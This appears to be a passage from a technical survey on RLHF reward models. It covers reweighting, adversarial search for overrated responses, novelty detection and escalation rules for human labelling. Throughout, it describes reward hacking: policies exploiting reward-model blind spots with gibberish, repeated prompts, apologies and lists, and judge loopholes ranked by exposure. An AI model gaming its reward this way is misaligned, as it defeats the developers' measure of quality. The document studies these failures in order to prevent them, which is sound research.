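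The correction gives each old pair of responses, A and B, the weight

w = (π_new(A) × π_new(B)) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B))

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current policy write a given response. If a few of the old pairs compare answers of more than 200 words, they now get large weights. That can reverse the slope without a single new vote.

Reweighting can't make up for missing judgments. The formula is always mathematically defined, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. But if the starting policy writes a court transcript once in a million responses, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has a 98% chance of containing no transcripts to reweight.

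Sparse coverage is also a problem because it lets a few votes determine the whole fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. A largest weight of 100 therefore requires about 10,000 times as many pairs as a largest weight of 1 for the same guarantee. To keep the estimates stable in their language-model experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so the reward model learned from almost equally weighted pairs.

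Even so, a gold model preferred the full method's summaries to reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training. But the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. At each stage, it uses the latest policy as the reference instead of the starting policy. In a single-run comparison, the full method gained 12.1 percentage points, and changing the reference policy alone gained 7.9. That leaves about 4 points for the reweighting, which is not much more than the standard deviation of 2 to 3 points between repeated runs.

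Reweighting needs no new votes, so it is worth trying first when the policy has moved toward responses that were uncommon but present in the old data. It can't help with responses missing from that data, such as the court transcript, so a person has to read and judge one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) has the same limit. It adapts the reward model to the policy's changing internal states, which can show that the policy has changed but contain no new evidence about what people prefer.

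### Searching for overrated responses

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to look for such errors.

1. The adversarial policy earns R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is around 10. It earns this only if R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.
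2. The developer keeps the responses on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
3. Each of these responses goes into a pair with an ordinary response that scores above average. The ordinary response automatically counts as the winner, so the pair needs no human vote.
4. About 1,000 such pairs join the training data, a new reward model learns from the enlarged set, and the search starts again.

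The search worked on three leading reward models. Four annotators checked about 50 pairs of responses per model. In each pair, the reward model had scored the adversarial response higher. The annotators preferred the other response in 100% of the pairs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. One model overrated responses that just repeated the prompt, another long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third text without punctuation.

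Policies could train about three times as long against the improved reward models before declining in quality. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar.

This method is an alternative to escalation, since it improves the reward model on unfamiliar outputs without human votes. Its weakness is that it assumes a response is bad if it scores high on one model and low on another. For the two larger reward models, annotators did not confirm this in about a fifth of the pairs. If nine in ten people liked the court transcript, an automatic label against it would wrongly train the reward model to penalise it. The method also misses any response that both models score too high. Automatic labels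 are good enough for gibberish, and human votes are more useful for plausible responses, where nobody knows in advance whether the score is too high.

Another option is to reduce the reward wherever it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces it both where models disagree and where annotators do. This cut exploitation of the reward by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence about language models. A discount for annotator disagreement would also steer a policy away from answers that half of its users prefer. A discount for model uncertainty keeps the policy away from court transcripts, but nobody learns whether people like them.

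Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), so penalising it would mostly add noise. The correlation was −0.70 on adversarial responses, but these came from a policy trained to make the models disagree. The correlation may be weaker on the unfamiliar outputs of an ordinary policy.

### Which unfamiliar outputs to label first

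When the reward model overrates an output, it does more harm than when it underrates one by the same amount. In the earlier example, overrating court transcripts by 3 points raised their share from 1% to about 17%, while underrating them by 3 points would cut it to 0.05%. Underrating may cost the policy a style that people would have liked, but few users see a bad response as a result. Most labels should therefore go to unfamiliar outputs with high scores, and the rest to a small random sample of unfamiliar outputs with low scores, so that good new styles are not all missed.

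In the example with 100 equally good responses, on average about two of the five unfamiliar ones score higher than every familiar one. If people judge only those high-scoring unfamiliar responses and the developer corrects their scores, the average error of the top-scoring response falls from 2.4 points to 0.5. Two responses picked at random would include the top-scoring one only 2% of the time. The developer needs a separate novelty score to identify the unfamiliar responses.

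A "high" score should mean high compared with other responses to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry training on pairs that share a prompt determines only the score differences within each prompt, so a 4 on one prompt may mean less than a 2 on another. Some training methods also use differences within a prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, a response that alone earns the reward is reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly as one that shares it with five others. An overrated response therefore does the most harm to training on a hard prompt, where genuine attempts at the task fail.

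How often a policy produces the outputs a reward model misjudges also matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which policies did not exploit a bias planted in the reward, and suggests that the behaviour the bias favoured was too rare for training to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea with language-model judges that checked answers to maths problems. They taught small policies to produce various kinds of worthless answer at different rates, and measured how often each judge accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates exposure.

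In 12 of the 36 main runs, all with hard prompts, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Suppose one flaw appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first flaw produces 12 wrongly rewarded responses per 1,000 and the second produces 4.5. The first is therefore more urgent, even though the judge accepts it less often.

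A developer can estimate without any votes how often the policy writes court transcripts, and needs people only to measure how much the reward model overrates them. The estimate goes out of date as the policy changes. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often went on to become a new exploit or replace the first one, so the developer should repeat the measurement in each round.

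Developers who prioritise unfamiliar outputs for human review miss errors that the reward model learned from familiar ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on it could start apologising in every response, and each apology might look like many in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends monitoring examples with extreme rewards during training. Developers should therefore also send human judges some of the highest-scoring responses that look familiar.

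## Detecting outputs outside the reward model's data

To label unfamiliar outputs while they are still rare, a developer has to find them before anyone has voted on them. A novelty score should be high for outputs unlike the reward model's training data and low for familiar ones, including familiar pairs that people disagree on. The three main types of novelty score use disagreement among several models, a variance that grows with distance from the training data, and the density of training data near the output's internal representation.

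### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models that a developer trains for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If member m gives response A a probability p_m of winning, and p̄ is the average over N members, the estimated mutual information is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(p_m)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits. With five reward models, the two basil pairs might look like this:

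| Pair | Five predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Transcript | 0.05, 0.95, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictions on the transcript pair scatter because the training data do not determine them, and each network extrapolates differently.

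Mutual information misses some of the outputs that matter most because it can never exceed the predictive entropy, which is small when the average prediction is close to 0% or 100%. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit is even lower for a small ensemble. Their result implies that five members with an average prediction of 95% can have at most 0.12 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.80 bits at an average of 50%. A developer who sends only outputs above 0.2 bits to human judges would therefore never send them a court transcript that the ensemble rates far above the plain paragraph.

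The spread of the reward margins does not have this limit. Suppose five reward models score the transcript 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points above the paragraph. All five probabilities are above 95%, so the mutual information is only 0.02 bits, but the margins have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The spread of the margins is the better choice for RLHF because training pushes the policy toward high scores.

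### Why one model's confidence is not enough

A single reward model takes less compute than an ensemble, but relying on its confidence can miss outputs outside its data. A developer who had trained only one of the five models in the table would have a four in five chance of seeing a confident prediction on the transcript pair. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same predictive entropy but different mutual information, at least one member of the ensemble is more confident about the input with higher mutual information than about the other.

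An experiment with images illustrates the problem. The training set, Dirty-MNIST, contains clear handwritten digits and ambiguous ones with several plausible readings. A network's entropy was low on the clear digits and high on the ambiguous ones, as it should be. On pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, entropy ranged from low to high, so no entropy threshold could separate clothing from digits.

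*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods of abstaining on 44 datasets of images and tables. Most of the methods reject predictions with a low confidence score, and this works on ordinary test data. One of the simplest uses the probability of the top class as its score. On tasks with two classes, when this method accepted 99% of items, its error rate was 49% of the rate from always guessing the majority class. When it accepted 70%, the figure fell to 36%.

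They then replaced the test images with random pixels, all of which a good rejector should refuse. None of the 16 methods in this test did so on all 20 image datasets, and on one dataset most of them accepted nearly all the noise. The most successful method, which used the entropy of an ensemble's output, still accepted 22% of the noise on average. An ensemble's average top-class probability, which ranked first at catching mistakes on ordinary data, accepted 35%. A likely reason for these failures is that, as in the earlier example of two normal distributions, the nearer class gets almost all the probability even if it is very far away.

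Confidence is no more reliable on text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to classify online comments as toxic or harmless, then mixed in maths problems. Using the top-class probability to separate the maths problems from the comments gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the maths problems. For a classifier of harmful chatbot answers, the same method gave an AUROC of 0.82 on maths problems but only 0.54 on some kinds of harm missing from its training data.

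### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement within an ensemble works as a novelty score only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On held-out data similar to the training data, the standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. On responses unlike that data, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The reward models' rankings also agreed less as reinforcement learning changed the policy, as they should if disagreement is to measure novelty.

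Reward models that shared a pretrained model were too similar, so they tended to overrate the same responses. But sharing one takes less compute than pretraining a separate model for each member of an ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it on its own version of the data, in which each comparison counted either twice or not at all. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that this ensemble's uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining was the cause.

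Varying the pretraining does not help with errors that come from the preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpful dialogue against an ensemble with varied pretraining, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. Every ensemble member scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement would not have revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

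Afrin and Shihab express this in two formulas. They split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is independent for each member. With J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Suppose an ensemble of five has a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of its average error is 4.05, and its expected disagreement is 0.2. Swapping the two standard deviations lowers the error variance to 1.05 and raises the disagreement to 3.2, so the more accurate ensemble has 16 times as much disagreement.

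No statistic computed from the ensemble members' scores can reveal the part of their error that they all share. If a response is one point better than the developer assumed, and every member's error is one point lower, all the scores stay the same. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human votes, to tell the two cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab also tested judges from three model families. Averaging four of them reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. The true number may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share.

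A developer can often spot a shared error in the policy's outputs even though the scores don't reveal it. The length of the outputs, the share that use lists and the amount of copied text are easy to compare with the preference data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found their examples this way.

### A constant for every prompt

The scores from an ensemble can also differ when its members agree on how the answers compare. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each member can add its own constant to all of them. Suppose one reward model gives both basil answers in the length pair a score of 1, and another gives both a score of 6. The models agree that the answers are equally good, but the short answer's score has a variance of 6.25 across them. A developer who used that variance as a novelty score would send a familiar pair to human judges unnecessarily.

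Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to (r⁺ + r⁻)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores toward zero, which fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to both. But it applies only to the training prompts, and the members' constants may differ again on new ones. Afrin and Shihab note that putting all the members on a common overall scale is not enough either, because the constants differ from prompt to prompt.

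The simplest remedy is to measure disagreement on margins, where the constants cancel. The margin should compare the policy's output with a familiar response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy. If both responses were court transcripts, every model might give a margin near zero, even if the models' scores for transcripts in general differed by 6 points.

### Variance that grows with distance

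*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the constant by training a model that reads both responses at once and outputs only a margin. It computes the novelty score with a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs one model and one pass per pair.

1. The network turns the prompt and the two responses into a list of numbers h, called features.
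2. A fixed layer of random cosines turns h into another list, φ. Pairs with similar features get similar values of φ, and pairs with very different features get nearly unrelated ones.
3. The raw margin is g = φᵀβ, where training sets the weights β.
4. After training, one more pass over the N training pairs adds up how much information they contain: Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ. Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i, I is the identity matrix and τ sets the strength of the prior.
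5. For a new pair, the uncertainty is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where λ is a scaling factor, and the final margin is g/u.

The sum in step 4 is the Fisher information from the earlier discussion of near-ties, with φ in place of the difference in features. The same numbers can serve as an example here, with length and format as separate entries of φ and with τ and λ set to 1. The 400 evenly split length pairs provide 100 units of information, so the variance φᵀΣφ for another length pair is 1/101, and u is 1.005. The data include no transcripts, so their variance is 1, and u is 1.41. A raw margin of 3 in favour of the transcript shrinks to 2.1, and the predicted preference falls from 95% to 89%. The developer can use u as the novelty score.

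Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons. The average u was higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. Within each benchmark, accuracy was lower on pairs with a higher u. Sending the pairs with the highest u to a language-model judge worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

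### Can SNGP separate the two uncertainties?

Mukhoti and colleagues state that SNGP cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but Xu and colleagues use it to do so, treating g as aleatoric and u as epistemic. The two positions mostly don't conflict, because each group is referring to a different output.

Mukhoti and colleagues discuss classifiers with many classes, where SNGP usually corrects the probabilities for the variance in a single step. The entropy of the corrected probabilities mixes the two uncertainties. Drawing many sample predictions could separate them in principle, but that would require the covariances between the scores of different classes, which SNGP does not model. A preference model has only one score, the margin, so it has no such covariances. Xu and colleagues also read u directly, before it is used to compute the final probability.

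The objection still applies to anyone who keeps only that probability. A raw margin of 1 with u = 1 gives 73%, and so does a raw margin of 2 with u = 2. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) prove a general version in *Decoupled PFNs*. Even knowing a predictive distribution exactly does not determine how much of the uncertainty is noise. A prediction with a variance of 1 could combine 0.9 of ignorance with 0.1 of noise, or the reverse. They got around this by training on synthetic problems, where they knew the noise level and could supply it as a second label. For preference pairs, repeated votes can provide similar information about noise.

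We can safely treat g as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only on familiar pairs, because a small g for the transcript pair is only an extrapolation. The value of u also depends slightly on how evenly the votes split. Because of the factor p(1 − p), 400 votes on pairs that split 95/5 supply only 19 units of information, so u is 1.025 for those pairs, compared with 1.005 for evenly split ones. This difference is tiny compared with the u of 1.41 for transcripts.

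In both benchmarks used by Xu and colleagues, every pair has a correct response, so they are a poor test of whether u stays low on pairs that annotators disagree on. A better test would compare u on familiar pairs where annotators were unanimous with u on familiar pairs where they were divided.

### Density in feature space

Mukhoti and colleagues' own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), also needs only one network. After training a classifier, they fit a normal distribution to the feature vectors of each class. The novelty score comes from the density at the new input's feature vector z:

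q(z) = Σ_y q(y) N(z; μ_y, Σ_y)

Here q(y) is the share of training examples in class y, and μ_y and Σ_y are the mean and covariance of that class's features. A low density means the input is novel. If the density is high, the classifier's entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

This worked as intended on Dirty-MNIST. The densities of digits and clothing did not overlap, while clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger shares of the data, the density at the test digits rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as expected if low density indicates ignorance and high entropy indicates ambiguity.

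But the method worked only with a suitable network. In feature collapse, a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, so no density estimate can tell them apart. This happened with two older network designs, VGG-16 and LeNet, whose densities for clothing overlapped with those for digits. Training doesn't require a classifier to preserve differences that don't help it classify the training data. Likewise, if no training pair contained a court transcript, a reward model might represent the transcript only by its advice about basil.

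The remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ with features f(x₁) and f(x₂), the distances should satisfy

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

for fixed positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both by combining residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which caps how far a layer can stretch distances.

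A developer can check for collapse by giving the reward model inputs known to be odd, such as mock transcripts, repeated prompts or text with gibberish in the middle. If the densities of these inputs fall within the range of the training data, the score will not flag similar outputs from the policy.

Even without collapse, near-distribution shifts are hard to detect. ImageNet-O consists of photographs of objects outside the thousand classes of the ImageNet training set. Its creators chose photographs that a standard network wrongly assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. The table gives AUROC values from Mukhoti and colleagues. The ensembles had five members for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

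| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network | One network's entropy | Ensemble mutual information | DDU density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
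| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.566 | 0.517 |

If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images catches 89% of unfamiliar ones when the AUROC is 0.979 but only 12% when it is 0.632. DDU was still the best of these scores on ImageNet-O with the two residual networks. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU was barely better than chance and worse than the ensemble.

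RLHF probably produces both kinds of shift. A court transcript differs greatly from the reward model's training data, so a good density score should catch it. A fluent proof with a new kind of gap is closer to ImageNet-O, because the policy has learned to write whatever the reward model confidently scores as good.

### Novelty scores on reward-model features

The best evidence on density scores for reward models comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which squeezes each response into a short feature vector that keeps what predicts preferences and discards the rest. They then measured how far each of the trained policy's responses was from the starting policy's responses, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

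d² = (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ)

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's features. This is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features. If the features are normally distributed, d² has a known distribution, and the developer can convert it to a p-value. With two features, for example, the p-value is exp(−d²/2), so a response at a distance of 5 has a p-value of about 4 in a million.

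Miao and colleagues flag responses whose p-value falls below a threshold and track the flagged share during training. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, about 1% of responses would be flagged if the policy had not changed. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the starting distribution.

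GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploiting the reward model, so the tests measure agreement with GPT-4's judgment rather than people's. The starting policy's responses are also only a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If people have since labelled many court transcripts, new transcripts will resemble that data but still be far from what the starting policy wrote. To decide which outputs to escalate, the developer should compute μ and S from the responses that people have compared, and update them after each round.

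The bottleneck itself could cause feature collapse. It discards information that did not affect preferences in the training data, which may include format if format never varied there. The outliers that Miao and colleagues found must have differed in features that the bottleneck kept.

Abbas and colleagues trained a detector directly on examples of unfamiliar text. They started from Starling-RM-7B, a public reward model that picks the right response 98% of the time on chat and 58% on reasoning. They left its weights unchanged and trained a single linear layer on its features to tell chat from maths and code. The detector was right 94.8% of the time with examples written by a language model and 95.2% with real examples. So the features of an ordinary reward model can contain enough information to recognise a kind of text that the model judges badly.

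But this detector had examples of the kind of text it would be tested on, and maths and code look very different from chat. Similar detectors trained on synthetic examples had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.85 on harm categories close to the training data. A developer can use this approach for a known weakness, but would not have thought to write example court transcripts before the policy produced one.

### Testing whether the two scores separate

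Several recent papers report novelty scores that also rise on contested pairs, which would send the wrong items to human judges. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes an ensemble trained on ImageNet whose aleatoric (ambiguity) and epistemic (novelty) estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In the studies it reviews, the two kinds of estimate performed about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and also at predicting disagreement among annotators.

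Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, then tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty scores could identify images from the other three. The aleatoric score often did better. In their largest networks, with about 41 million parameters, mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty. Adding ensemble members raised that share. But even with five members, the paper's bound implies that the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the ensemble's average prediction is more one-sided than about 93/7, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

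These results are less damaging for preference data than they appear, because benchmarks like CIFAR-10 and MNIST contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that if one kind of uncertainty is known to be low, total uncertainty is a good measure of the other. In a set of clear images, almost any uncertainty therefore indicates novelty. This doesn't hold for preference data such as MultiPref, where divergent pairs are common. A score based on total or aleatoric uncertainty would flag many of those pairs as novel.

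Ambiguity and epistemic scores seem to separate better when each is trained on its own kind of evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, trained their text classifier's ambiguity output on annotators' ratings. The classifier's epistemic score was higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, while its ambiguity score was nearly the same on both. The ambiguity score tracked human disagreement only on datasets whose training labels recorded that disagreement, which suggests that the separation came more from the labels than from the network's design.

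*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, notes that aleatoric and epistemic scores can both rise when images are corrupted. It therefore checks the aleatoric score against disagreement among annotators and the epistemic score against a known shift in the data. A reward-model developer can run the same check with pairs that have several votes each and policy outputs from early and late in training. The novelty score should be higher for late outputs than for early ones, but about the same for familiar pairs whether their votes are unanimous or split. If it is also higher for split votes, it is partly measuring disagreement, and some labels meant for unfamiliar outputs will go to familiar pairs that annotators disagree on.

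## Combining the two scores into an escalation rule

A developer with a novelty score and a predicted split (the disagreement score) should check novelty first, because the model that predicts splits was trained on familiar pairs and its prediction for the transcript pair is unreliable. If the developer relied on a prediction of an even split, the pair would join the contested ones and nobody would judge it. A prediction of a clear preference would leave the reward model's ranking in place, even if it were wrong.

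### The procedure

In each round, the developer pairs every new policy response with a familiar response to the same prompt and then follows these steps.

1. Compute the novelty score of every new response, including those the reward model is confident about.
2. For familiar responses, read the predicted split. Accept the reward model's verdict if the split is lopsided, and treat the pair as contested if it is close to even.
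3. Among the unfamiliar responses, screen out gibberish.
4. Rank the remaining unfamiliar responses by how often the policy writes that kind of response, how far its score is above the average for the prompt, and how much harm a bad one would do.
5. Starting at the top, buy one vote on each of several similar responses.
6. Buy more votes on that kind of response only while the split is still unknown.
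7. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, and refit the novelty score and both thresholds.

Gibberish needs its own screening step because it is highly novel. Otherwise, looping text and repeated prompts would use up votes on comparisons with predictable outcomes. Simple checks for copied or repeated text should catch much of it, and a language model can flag unreadable text. If the reward model gave a nonsensical response a high score, the developer should add it to the training data as an automatic loser, as Bukharin and colleagues did, because deleting it would leave the reward model's error uncorrected. A strict filter might also remove the court transcript because it is odd, so a person should check a small sample of what the filter removes.

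Including stakes can change the ranking in step 4 a lot. Suppose 1% of responses are court transcripts that score 3 points above average, and 0.2% give medication doses in a new format that scores 2 points above average. Per 1,000 responses, that is 30 excess points for the transcripts and 4 for the doses. If a bad answer about doses does 20 times as much harm, the weighted figures are 30 and 80, and the doses should go to human judges first. The excess score shows how strongly training will reinforce the new format, but it is not itself an error, since people may like the format.

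The earlier calculation of a vote's value gives a rough stopping point for step 6. Starting from a uniform belief, the first vote on a new kind of response provides 0.28 bits of information. After ten votes, the next one provides about 0.06 bits, whether the ten split 5–5 or 8–2. Ten votes per kind is therefore a reasonable default, with more where the stakes are high. The calculation assumes that votes split in the same proportion on every response of a given kind, which the developer can check by collecting two votes on some of the pairs.

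### Four combinations

| | Clear preference | Contested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Accept the reward model's verdict, and have people check a small random sample. | Train on the existing split and buy no more votes, unless an expert or a ruling could settle the matter. |
| Unfamiliar | Buy a few votes, correct the score and stop. | Buy votes until the split is visible, then treat the pair as familiar and contested. |

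Only votes can tell the two unfamiliar cases apart, so both start with the same action.

The random check on familiar, clear pairs can catch errors that the reward model may have learned from its training data, such as favoring apologies, which neither score would reveal. Conversely, the reward model may judge an unfamiliar response correctly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) similarly sorts robots' attempts at a task by whether the situation was familiar and whether the attempt succeeded. A good failure predictor has to score familiar failures higher than unfamiliar successes, which a pure novelty score would not do. In RLHF, some human votes on unfamiliar responses will likewise only confirm the reward model's judgment.

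### A budget of 500 labels

Suppose predictive entropy flags 2,000 familiar contested pairs and 800 unfamiliar ones. All of them have a predicted preference of about 50%, so entropy can't rank one group above the other. The developer can collect only 500 labels. If the developer draws pairs at random from the flagged set, about 500 × 800/2,800 = 143 will be unfamiliar and the other 357 will be contested. If the developer ranks the flagged pairs by novelty first, all 500 labels will go to unfamiliar pairs.

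Based on the earlier table, a first vote on an unfamiliar pair provides 0.28 bits, and a vote on a pair already predicted to split judges evenly provides about 0.03. The random draw therefore yields about 51 bits in total and the novelty-first rule about 140. If the 800 unfamiliar pairs fall into 50 groups of similar responses, 500 labels also allow ten votes per group, although later votes in a group provide less information than the first.

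A real novelty score will put some pairs in the wrong group. Suppose the developer labels the 500 pairs with the highest novelty scores, and the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups. With an AUROC of 0.979, which DDU reached on house numbers, about 490 of the 500 would be unfamiliar. With an AUROC of 0.632, its best result on ImageNet-O, only about 219 would be unfamiliar. That is still better than 143, but more than half of the labels would go to contested pairs.

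The example starts from pairs that entropy has flagged. This makes the two rules easy to compare, but it is a poor way to run the procedure because entropy never flags a court transcript that the reward model confidently scores 3 points too high. Step 1 therefore applies the novelty score to every response.

### The cost of accepting and rejecting

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied classifiers that must reject both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones they would misclassify. Accepting a correct prediction carries no penalty, accepting a wrong prediction on a familiar input carries a penalty of β, and accepting an unfamiliar input carries a penalty of 1 − β. They found that some scores designed to detect novelty did worse on this joint task than the classifier's plain confidence. One such score separated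 familiar from unfamiliar images better only because it rated wrong predictions on familiar images more like correct ones.

Xia and Bouganis also raise the objection that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty may do no harm if the system rejects both kinds of input. This is right for a system that only abstains, but a developer choosing where to use votes still has to tell the two kinds apart, because the length pair and the transcript pair need different treatment after rejection.

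Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for the joint problem when all the distributions are known. Rejecting a familiar input costs ε₁, predicting on an unfamiliar one costs ε₂, and rejecting an unfamiliar one costs ε₃. Let r(x) be the predictor's expected loss on x if x is familiar, π the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and g(x) the density of x among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. The odds that x is unfamiliar are then g(x) × π/(1 − π). Comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting shows that rejection is cheaper when

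r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > ε₁

For example, if a wrong verdict on a familiar pair has a loss of 1, and ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.5, ε₃ = 0.1 and π = 0.2, then the weight on g(x) is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

| Pair | r(x) | g(x) | Left-hand side | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, with a 95% preference | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Length pair | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 | Reject |
| Transcript, scored 3 points above the paragraph | 0.05 | 50 | 5.05 | Reject |

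A single confidence threshold uses only r(x), which is the same for the first and third pairs, so it must accept both or reject both.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* by limiting the share of inputs that can be rejected. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when there is no penalty for accepting unfamiliar inputs, and to a threshold on the density ratio when errors on familiar inputs are ignored. They also show that a confidence threshold can fail badly when some inputs belong to a class missing from the training data. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of belonging to the missing class, a 36% chance of being a cat and a 4% chance of being a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs rescales the last two probabilities to sum to 100% and reports 90% confidence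 in "cat".

### What the joint rule leaves out

The rule in the table rejects the length pair, although a human judge can't improve on the verdict. It applies the same penalty ε₁ for rejecting any familiar input, whatever the human would then say. Subtracting the human's expected loss from r(x), as in the earlier deferral rule, corrects this. For the length pair, the left-hand side falls from 0.51 to 0.01, so the pair stays with the model.

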